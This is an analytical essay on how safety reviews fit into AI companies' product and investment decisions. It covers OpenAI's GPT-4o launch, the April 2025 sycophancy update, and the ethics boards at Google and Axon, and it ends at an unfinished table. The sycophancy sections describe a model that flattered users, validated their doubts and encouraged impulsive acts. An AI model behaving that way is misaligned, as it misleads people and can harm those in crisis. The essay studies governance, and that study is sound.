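# Safety review inside product and investment decisions at AI companies

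## Which decisions a safety review can be part of

A safety review at an AI company examines what harm a model, or a plan to build one, could do, and whether the company's precautions are good enough to go ahead. Companies arrange these reviews in very different ways. Sometimes the reviewers work through the question with the decision-makers. Sometimes a committee outside the product line gives its opinion, or the review starts only after the company has promised customers a date. The arrangement matters because a company makes many decisions about a model before the public sees it, and a review can affect only decisions that have not yet been made.

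Many AI developers have a frontier safety framework, a set of published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides ("frontier" models are the most capable of their day). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and noted that most such risk management is still voluntary. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements they share include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests during training and before and after deployment, and some form of oversight inside and outside the company.

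### One model, from budget to public release

A hypothetical company is about to build a model called Heron. It expects to spend $1 billion on building and launching Heron and to earn $1.5 billion from it. These invented figures make it easier to see what stopping would cost at each step.

Heron begins as an item in a budget. The chief executive and the head of finance usually decide whether to spend a sum this large, with the board's approval. This is an investment decision, which means a choice to commit money, computing power or staff, including through acquisitions and funding rounds. If they say no before the company has signed a long contract for computing power, it gives up the $500 million of profit it hoped for and may fall behind a competitor, but it loses little else. Once it has signed, it owes much of the billion whether or not it ever trains Heron.

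The scaling decision is the choice to start, continue or enlarge the training of a more capable model. The head of research normally makes it, within the budget, and can revisit it at any point during training. Heron first learns to predict the next words in a very large body of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training adjusts the model so that it more often does what scored well.

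Stopping costs more by this point. Suppose the company has spent $800 million on Heron when a test gives a worrying result. It can't recover that money, but another $200 million will finish Heron and bring in $1.5 billion. Abandoning it therefore forfeits $1.3 billion, compared with $500 million at the budget stage. Every dollar spent adds a dollar to the cost of stopping, even for a manager who ignores past spending, as economics textbooks advise.

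A pause loses less work than cancellation, because engineers save copies of the model during training and can resume from one of them. But the chips sit idle or go to other work in the meantime, and rivals keep going. OpenAI has described its own pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek-language news report. Precautions short of a pause, such as keeping more autonomous models contained, are also likely to use substantial computing power and slow training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

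Reviewers may want a say at this stage even if no customer ever uses Heron. A model may write and run programs during reinforcement learning, so it can do damage while it is still being trained. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work on stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally that documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

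Much of the evidence in a review comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do at its best, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in protected software, rather than how it usually behaves with customers. Under OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that refusals do not hide an ability. They run automated tests with warning levels fixed in advance. If the results leave doubt, they can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

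A test result can affect both the release of a model and its further development. OpenAI distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys such a model. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. It must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

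Heron is now good enough to write code for the company's own engineers. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, before or without public release. It requires an access decision, which sets who may use the model, which capabilities are switched on, and under what conditions. Research or engineering managers can often make this decision themselves because there is no launch to coordinate. Reversing it uses up working hours and slows work on the next model if Heron was helping to build it, but it doesn't break a contract with anyone outside the company. Internal use can still be risky. OpenAI's rules require safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its operators' intentions) before the company deploys a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale.

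Next the company offers Heron to forty outside organisations. Making a model or feature available to anyone outside the company is a release decision. Choosing the forty, and keeping some of Heron's hacking abilities switched off for thirty of them, are further access decisions, which the head of product would usually make with security and legal staff. The methods OpenAI lists for controlling access include identity checks, rate limits, special rules for trusted customers and gradually widening the group. The company can still withdraw Heron and knows whom to contact, but doing so now means breaking contracts and disrupting customers who have built on it.

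Public release is the decision outsiders notice, and the chief executive or a deputy normally makes it. By the eve of the launch, the company has spent the whole $1 billion, and cancelling would forfeit all $1.5 billion of expected revenue, less whatever Heron is worth as an internal tool. After the launch, how hard it is to withdraw Heron depends on how the company released it. If Heron runs on the company's own servers, the company can switch it off but must then deal with the customers who lose access. If the company has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies.

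A system card is a public document, usually released at launch, in which the developer reports what it tested, what it found and which safeguards it added. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to the Preparedness Framework that the company wrote to meet legal requirements, lists system cards as one of the places where it publishes details of its risk assessments. By the time the card is published, the company has already approved the model. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development, internal use or deployment once the risk that remains after safeguards is within acceptable levels.

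The release decision also comes up more than once. The earlier assessment can become outdated if the company lets customers retrain Heron on their own data, adds a significant feature or publishes the weights. OpenAI includes such changes among the deployments that may need new testing.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides much the same path into three stages. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). At internal deployment it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely, and at external deployment it adds protection against large-scale misuse. The investment decision comes before all three stages, so a company could follow every step and still have committed the money before any reviewer looked at the plan.

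### Where reviewers sit and what they can stop

Two terms describe how much power a safety review has. In an advisory review, the decision-maker is free to ignore the conclusion. An approval gate is a point that a project may not pass until a named person or body has approved it. Two other terms describe where the review sits relative to the business decision. An embedded review is a required step of that decision, done with the people who make it. A separate ethics board is a standing body outside the product line that gives advice or rulings on ethical questions. People often assume that a review described by either of these last two terms has power, but neither term implies it.

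Suppose the rules require a safety researcher to attend every launch meeting for Heron. She has seen all the test results and objects, but the head of product launches it anyway. Her review was embedded but advisory. If Heron could not launch without her signature, her review would be an approval gate, even if she attended the same meetings.

The company could also have a board of five academics who meet four times a year, have no desks in the building, and know Heron mostly from slides. If the company's charter forbids any military sale without the board's consent, the board can veto those sales, though it may have no say in whether to train the model. Without that clause, the board can only advise.

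OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of the distinction. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, examines the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to deploy. That person may reject the recommendation or decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in the framework's word, "filibuster". The board of directors, which is much further from the daily work, can reverse the decision. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, so these details may change.

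Someone outside the company can also hold the veto. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of governance and engineering practices, describes a compulsory "building code" for AI. Under this code, an outside authority, such as an independent oversight committee, assesses a system before launch, and the developer may not sell the system until the authority approves it.

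Lu and colleagues distinguish management teams (including board members, executives, and managers for legal affairs, compliance and risk) from development teams (including product managers, designers, developers and testers). A compliance manager and a tester both work inside the company, but the tester may learn of a problem weeks earlier than the manager, and the manager may be the only one of them whose objection reaches the chief executive.

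Embedded review is easy to confuse with another use of the word "embedded". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* uses it for outside evaluators who work on the company's premises. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these evaluators can receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, and can talk with the researchers responsible. ITPro mentions no right to halt a training run or a launch, so by its account the evaluators may inform a decision without being a required step in it.

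### Five questions for any review

Five questions are a better guide than a title or an organisation chart to how much a review could have changed. They apply equally to a committee of outsiders and to an engineer with a checklist.

1. When did the review come, relative to the commitments? A commitment is anything that makes stopping costlier later, such as an announced date, a signed contract, a revenue plan or a finished training run. The same objection may cost a redesign before the commitment and a public climbdown after it. Dates therefore matter more here than the length of the review.

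2. Who could stop the project? The answer should be a person or a body with a defined power. It should also cover who could overrule them, and whether they could refuse outright or only delay the project and attach conditions. A power that nobody has ever used is hard to judge from outside: perhaps no project deserved a refusal, or perhaps nobody dared to issue one.

3. What were the reviewers told? They may have had the model itself, the full test results or a two-page summary. It also matters whether they could ask for more. The Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI receives a report on the model's capabilities and may call for deeper tests before it makes a recommendation. Reviewers without that right depend on what the development team thought worth measuring.

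4. On whom did they depend? Independence is the degree to which reviewers' pay, careers and information do not depend on those they review. The three can come apart. An outside academic may have a secure salary and still know only what the company chooses to show her, while an employee may see everything and owe his next promotion to the head of product. At OpenAI, the company's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them.

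5. Which decisions lay outside their remit? A strict gate at release has no hold on a model that the company uses only internally. The risk procedures in the Frontier Governance Framework apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal ones. The Preparedness Framework reaches further back, into development, and lets the advisory group recommend investments that future safeguards will need. Its list of the group's duties at OpenAI includes no review of acquisitions, funding rounds or the purchase of computing power.

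## A launch date set before the safety tests: GPT-4o

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, and put it into ChatGPT. The launch was the first big chance to apply the company's new Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's leaders had chosen the launch date before the framework's tests began. Eleven months later the company released an update to the model, although some of its own testers thought the new version felt wrong. It withdrew the update within days.

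### One week in May 2024

The main account of the launch is a July 2024 *Washington Post* report, which the *Sun Journal* also carried. The reporters spoke to three people familiar with the testing, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. They also spoke to a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who withheld his name, and a company spokesperson, Lindsey Held, who replied on the record.

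By the representative's account, he realised in April that the team would have little time to test the model. He spoke to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and they agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited.

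Before the tests started, OpenAI invited employees to a party to celebrate the launch. Testers then ran the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from staff. One of the anonymous sources said OpenAI had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

No one in the article disputes that the tests took a week, but people disagree about whether that was long enough. The representative said that it was, though he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but admitted that the launch had been stressful. She pointed to extensive internal and external tests, and to multimedia features that OpenAI had held back for more safety work. She also said the company would allow more time in future. The critics had expected GPT-4o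 to pass, but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

The *Post*'s reporting is therefore good evidence about the order of events but weak evidence that anything dangerous got through, since it describes no catastrophic risk that the testers missed. A party is also easy to cancel, so the invitations matter mainly as a sign of how settled the date was. The fallback plan is the best point in OpenAI's favour, because a bad result could have changed which version the public received, though probably not the date.

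Critics often cite two resignations from the company alongside this episode. Jan Leike, who led a team working on the long-term dangers of AI, left days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described safety work rushed to meet a shipping date. Saunders had resigned in February, three months before GPT-4o came out, so his remark is better evidence of earlier practice than of what happened in May.

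In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that Altman learned Google would present a new model on 14 May and moved GPT-4o's launch forward from later in the year to 13 May. It also alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned testing to a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming (deliberate attempts to misuse a model or make it misbehave). The *Post* had reported complaints from staff, but not that Altman overruled anyone, that Google's plans determined the date, or that months of testing had originally been planned.

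Other plaintiffs have repeated these claims. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that Altman overruled his safety team. Florida alleges that OpenAI squeezed the evaluation into one week to beat a Google launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. These are not three independent confirmations, because Tech Justice Law Project also worked on the Raine complaint, and the Lines and Raine complaints quote the same anonymous remark about the party. OpenAI told the court in the Raine case that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

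The lawsuits also conflate two kinds of testing. The tests that were compressed into a week, according to the *Post*, were for catastrophic risks. Even a month of those tests might not have covered how the model talks to a suicidal teenager.

The Raines' lawyers make a separate argument on that question, based on the system card OpenAI published for a later model, GPT-5. They infer from it that OpenAI had first tested GPT-4o with single questions, on which the model scored 100% in the category of self-harm instructions, compared with 73.5% in conversations of several turns. Harder questions in the second test could explain some of that drop. If the inference is right, though, OpenAI could have run the first test for another three months without learning more about long conversations.

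### How a fixed date changes the decision

An invented example shows why the order of the date and the tests matters. A company has a model ready to launch, and the model may have a serious fault. Call the chance of a fault *p*, the loss the company would count if it launched a faulty model *H*, and the cost of delay *C*. Assume that a delay gives the company time to find and repair any fault. The company should then delay if

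*p* × *H* > *C*

Let *H* be 100. Before the company announces a date, a delay does the company little damage, say *C* = 2, so it waits whenever the chance of a fault is above 2%. After the announcement, a delay means a cancelled event, annoyed customers and perhaps a rival's product in the headlines. With the same model and the same people deciding, *C* is now 8, so the company waits only if the chance of a fault is above 8%.

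The chance that a model which passes its safety tests still has a serious fault depends on how thorough the tests are. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models like this one have a serious fault, and that the tests never flag a sound model. If a long test catches 90 of the faulty models, then 10 of the 910 models that pass are faulty, or 1.1%. If a short test catches only 50, then 50 of the 950 that pass are faulty, or 5.3%.

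| Testing so far | Chance of a fault after a clean result | No date announced (waits above 2%) | Date announced (waits above 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long test | 1.1% | Ships | Ships |
| Short test | 5.3% | Waits | Ships |
| No test | 10% | Waits | Waits |

Announcing a launch date makes no difference after a long test, but after a short one it leads a company to ship when it would otherwise have waited. The fixed date can also be the reason the test was short, in which case it both leaves more faults undetected and makes the company more willing to accept them.

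The bottom row shows that with no test at all, even the committed company would hold the launch. A hurried test reassures it just enough to go ahead, so with these numbers the public may be worse off than if the company had admitted that it knew nothing yet.

The assumption that a delay removes every fault is generous. If the delay only gives the company time to run the long test, that test will find 40 of the 50 faulty models that passed the short one. Waiting then saves an expected 4.2 rather than 5.3. That is still between 2 and 8, so both companies decide as before.

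The committed company in this example has not made the sunk-cost error of treating money already spent as a reason to carry on. Suppose it had spent 6 on advertisements that would work just as well a month later. A delay would waste none of that money and would cost only 2. A manager who added the 6 anyway, insisting that the company can't throw away its campaign, would put the cost of delay at 8 and ship when he should have waited. He would be right to count the 6 if the advertisements named the date and the company would have to buy them again.

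The two managers look the same from outside but need different remedies. Clearer thinking would correct the first manager's mistake, but the second is already thinking clearly, so explaining sunk costs to him won't change his decision. His company has to test before it announces a launch date, or make missing the date less damaging.

OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o was an attempt at the latter. With an older, tested version in reserve, the company could have held back the newest one and still kept its event, which lowers *C*. But the plan applied if the tests found something alarming, and the danger of a short test is that it misses faults. To guard against missed faults, OpenAI would have needed to launch the older version whenever it ran out of time to test the new one properly.

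*H* includes only what the company counts as its own loss, such as lost customers, repairs and legal bills, so it is smaller than the full harm a fault would do. Suppose people outside the company would suffer a further 300. The full harm would then be 400, and if the company counted all of it, an announced date with *C* = 8 would give a threshold of 2%, the same as before the announcement. Lawsuits like the Raines' can make the company pay for part of that outside harm. But outsiders also lose something when a useful product arrives late, and *C* leaves that out, so a full calculation would have to add outsiders' losses to both *H* and *C*.

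### April 2025: good scores and uneasy testers

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o went wrong even though it had no public deadline. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and made no effort to announce it. The fullest official account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release.

OpenAI had changed several things in the training at once, including adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, this version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

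Before release, the new version went through several kinds of review:

- automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, and of the model's personality
- safety tests with the power to block a launch, mostly about harm that a malicious user could do
- conversations with experienced staff, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks"
- an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings and habits with those of other users

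The automated tests mostly looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company could not measure what the testers had sensed. It had to choose between their impression and the users' approval, and it went with the users and launched the model. OpenAI now describes that decision as "the wrong call".

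The A/B test deserved less weight than it got. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used similar feedback to judge whether the training had worked. A model that has learned to flatter people will do well on such a test because it flatters them. In the terms of the invented example, the test caught almost none of these faults, so the good result should have barely changed the estimate of *p*. The testers' unease was the only sign of a problem.

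Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) and their colleagues at the *New York Times* interviewed more than forty current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Staff called the new version HH. It stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, which had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team. The Model Behavior team, which looks after the chatbot's tone, found that HH did too much to keep conversations going and gave too much praise.

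OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, but three employees told the *Times* that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The article places this before the release. If the employees are right, the decision-makers had more than a vague feeling to go on. Testing for sycophancy was also not new, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

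OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained at once. One jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to reverse the release. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

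Afterwards the company changed its rules. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

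Under the old process, the vibe check was advisory, and the people deciding set it aside. The new rule is closer to an approval gate, but OpenAI did not say who would give or withhold approval. That matters a lot when the evidence of a problem is one team's sense that something feels wrong and the head of a product has a chart showing rising metrics.

### What the rollback left in place

The version that OpenAI restored, known inside the company as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose by going back further. An older, less flattering version might have been safer for some users, but it would have been a worse product, and that concern influenced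 the rollback as well.

GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The *Times* found nearly fifty cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Reporters collected these cases one by one, so the count doesn't measure how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how many the flattery made worse. The April update could not have contributed to Adam Raine's death, because he died on 11 April, two weeks before its release. His parents' lawsuit concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o.

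The disputes over harm are now in the courts. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also blames his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The company objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint used selected parts of his chats that needed more context.

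In October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed suits of their own. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly claim that OpenAI promised safety that its products did not have. They also allege that the company rushed releases with too little testing, and they describe the models' sycophancy as a means of making users dependent. The public evidence about April 2025 is mixed on that last claim. OpenAI favoured a version that brought people back more often, but withdrew it within days.

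None of these claims has been proven in court yet. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that a California court has coordinated twelve of the cases so that one court can manage them. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge was ruling on whether that suit could proceed alongside similar cases in state court. Neither order decides whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o properly.

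### The case for releasing early

There is a serious argument that OpenAI was right to move fast, or at least not far wrong. Some faults show up only when large numbers of people use a model in ways that no tester thought of. Altman made this case at a conference in April 2025, in remarks that the Raines' lawyers quote in the Edelson PC complaint. He said that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". The sycophancy episode partly supports his view, because OpenAI's tests had missed the fault and the public found it over a weekend.

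If the company can withdraw a bad version quickly, *H* is smaller. Suppose a quick rollback cuts the loss from a fault from 100 to 20. The company with no announced date would then wait only if the chance of a fault were above 10%. It would be right to ship after the short test, because it would lose more from weeks of further delay than the extra testing would save.

This argument is stronger for faults that users notice and report. HH's flattery was easy to spot, and OpenAI's most vocal users mocked it in public. A person who is slipping into a delusion with the chatbot's encouragement is much less likely to complain, because he thinks the conversation is going well. In March, Altman and other leaders had received odd messages from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the secrets of the universe to them. At that time, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence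 operations and child exploitation, and were not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. A fault that few users report can last for months, and a rollback doesn't help the people it has already hurt.

OpenAI has since begun to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If that works, the company will learn of such faults sooner, and early release will be easier to defend than it was in the spring of 2025. But the commercial pressure remains. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

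## Ethics boards outside the product line: Google and Axon

The testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o worked for the company that wanted to launch it. A separate ethics board is one way to avoid that problem, because people with jobs elsewhere can object without risking their careers. Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, set up such a board in 2018, and Google set up one in 2019 that lasted nine days. Axon's board lasted about four years. The company took its advice on face recognition but later announced an armed drone over its objections.

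### Google's council of 2019

Google published a set of AI principles in June 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI for analysing US military drone footage. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to advise on hard cases under those principles. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including a philosopher, an economist who studies privacy and a former US deputy secretary of state. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

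Kent Walker, the Google executive who announced the council, told a conference that it would review the company's projects and plans and report on whether any broke the principles. He said its reports "will help keep us honest". The council would have no set agenda and no veto, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019).

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson was one of the eight members. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) explained that they were going to spend a full day of their first meeting looking for weaknesses in a draft policy on face recognition. Google was not selling face recognition at the time, so the review would have taken place before its outcome could disappoint customers. The review was well timed, but the members had very few days for their work. Bryson estimated that this one day was a quarter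 or more of the time Google expected from each member, which makes at most four days each, or 32 working days a year for all eight, to cover all of Google's AI.

Two of the appointments drew criticism immediately. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, which made her an awkward choice after Maven. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and many Google employees considered her hostile to transgender people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. On 1 April a group of staff published an open letter calling for her removal, and 2,476 employees signed it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019). Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy economist, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. On 4 April, before the members had ever met, Google updated its announcement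 to say that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company was ending it.

The choice of members explains why the council ended so fast. If Google had left James out, the council would probably have held its first meeting in April. Google also made the appointments hard to defend by never telling the public how it had made them. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, said in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* that more explanation might have changed the debate. According to Bryson, Google did have criteria, which it explained to her privately after the row had started. It wanted people who knew things its own staff did not, who would criticise it bluntly, and who would also listen and change their minds.

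Even if the council had survived April, it would have had other problems. Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, pointed out that Google expected the members to work unpaid, and that nobody knew which projects they would monitor, whom they would report to or which executive would act on their advice. Several of the experts in MIT Technology Review thought the council needed real authority, including the power to refuse a project. Bryson, by contrast, wrote that Google had never meant the council to control the company, and that its value lay in thinking differently from the people already there.

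Bryson's argument holds only for some decisions. Eight blunt outsiders could well have improved a draft policy that Google wanted to get right, but without a formal veto they could have done little about a project that Google badly wanted to launch. The council ended because of its membership, and its design would have limited its influence had it continued. The staff who signed the letter had no formal veto either, but Google depends on its employees, and within three days of the letter it had dropped the council altogether, which was more than the signers had asked for.

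### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon asked its ethics board to advise on AI products that the company was considering or developing, but not to approve them. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how the board worked. Its eleven members included technologists, lawyers and people with experience in policing and civil rights. They held two full meetings a year, each usually lasting two days, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly took part.

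The members had good access to information. They signed agreements to keep products secret during development, but could discuss a product freely once Axon had made it public. They sent detailed questions to engineers and said Axon had never refused them an answer. The early meetings went less well because Axon's presentations left little time for discussion, and on one occasion the members learned of a product shortly before the meeting about it. Axon then began to send briefings in advance and plan the meetings around its development schedule. The members considered it essential to hear about a product as early as possible, before design changes became too expensive.

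Axon's ethics board spent more time on face recognition than on any other technology. Axon was already developing software that detects faces in body-camera footage so that police can blur them before releasing a video, and the board supported this. Face matching, by contrast, identifies a person by comparing a face with a database. In June 2019 the board advised that the technology was not yet reliable enough for body cameras. It made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour, and a false match is especially dangerous when a police officer acts on it. The board asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching products.

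Axon followed the advice. Three years later, nine members of the board listed the lack of face recognition in Axon's products as an example of their influence, in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). (The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff.)

It is hard to know how much credit the board deserves for this. Axon had told the members that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, so following the advice meant not starting something. Counting every idea a company drops after its board objects overstates the board's influence if the company would have dropped some of them anyway. A more convincing example in the same statement is Axon's withdrawal of a new tool for collecting data from social media sites. The company gave up something it already had, although the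 only account of the board's part comes from the members themselves.

### The vote on the Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or a robot. The members deliberated on the plan for more than a year. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) describes the deliberations from the side of the members who resigned.

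The board decided to judge only the use of a Taser-equipped drone that it found most persuasive, which was stopping an armed person from a distance without killing anyone. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers who face an armed person often use their guns instead. The members drew up safeguards for a small trial. Axon would rule out lethal weapons and autonomous firing, a lock would prevent each shot until a supervisor had approved it, and police forces would need permission from legislators to use the drone. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a trial with all of these safeguards.

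The four in the minority argued that police in the United States shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and that the drone could prevent many of these deaths. They thought a trial in a few cities, with the safeguards in place, was worth the risk. The eight in the majority took this benefit seriously but doubted that police forces would keep to the rules. The country has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. Officers fired by one agency often find work at another, and a Florida study found that agencies there employed almost 1,100 previously fired officers in any given year. A careful agency might run a good trial, but if it succeeded, Axon could then sell the drone to many others.

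On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The members had not yet had a chance to explain their votes to the company. A gunman had just killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Smith said the shooting had prompted the announcement. The drones would be installed in the ceilings of schools and other buildings, and a remote operator would use the building's cameras to fly them at an attacker. Axon said it would have a working proof of concept the following year.

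The board had talked briefly about school shootings but had never evaluated the idea. Many members thought it would not work, since such attackers often wear body armour and a drone cannot get through a closed door. They also objected to the cameras and had warned Axon against constant surveillance for years. They heard about the announcement shortly before Axon made it and pleaded with the company to hold back.

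The members had always known that Axon might run the trial despite their vote. They objected that the company had promised to consult them before making decisions and announcements of this kind, and had broken that promise. Nine of them resigned on 6 June. Published accounts give the board eleven, twelve or thirteen members; twelve is probably right, because twelve members voted in May. Axon paused the project and said that it had meant the announcement "to initiate a conversation", according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

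The resignations seem to have achieved what the vote did not, although they were not the only pressure on Axon. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director sat on the board, also thanked members of the public who had complained on social media. The members could resign only once, whereas a board with a veto can refuse one product and still review the next. This board disbanded shortly after the nine left. By January 2023 Smith was again trying to win public acceptance for armed drones, and the former members could object only as outsiders.

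In 2019 the board said it would reconsider its advice on face recognition if the technology became far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups. After June 2022 there was no such board to decide whether that had happened.

Axon announced a replacement later that year, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with eleven members in the United States and seven in the United Kingdom. The council gives feedback on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens", according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023).

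### Why Axon listened once and not the second time

The board had no formal power in either case, but Axon had more to lose by saying no the second time. In 2019 it had no face matching product and no team building one, so saying no meant giving up only a future possibility. By June 2022 it had spent at least a year planning ION and had filed for patents, and its chief executive was promoting the idea in public.

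The board had also spent a year reviewing a different plan from the one Axon announced in 2022. It considered a small police trial, and Axon then announced drones for schools. In 2019, by contrast, the board advised on the choice the company faced, which was whether to develop face matching. Even an early, careful and well-informed review can miss the decision that matters if the company can change the plan afterwards without returning to the board.

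This makes the Axon case different from GPT-4o, where testing started after OpenAI had chosen the launch date. Axon's board heard about ION at the planning stage but heard late about the announcement. That was a business decision, which Smith could make in the days after a shooting while the board was still preparing to write up its reasons. The board's only protection against such a decision was a promise to consult it, which it could enforce only by leaving.

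### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal form, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. The two boards differed on most of these.

| Design choice | Google's council | Axon's first board |
|---|---|---|
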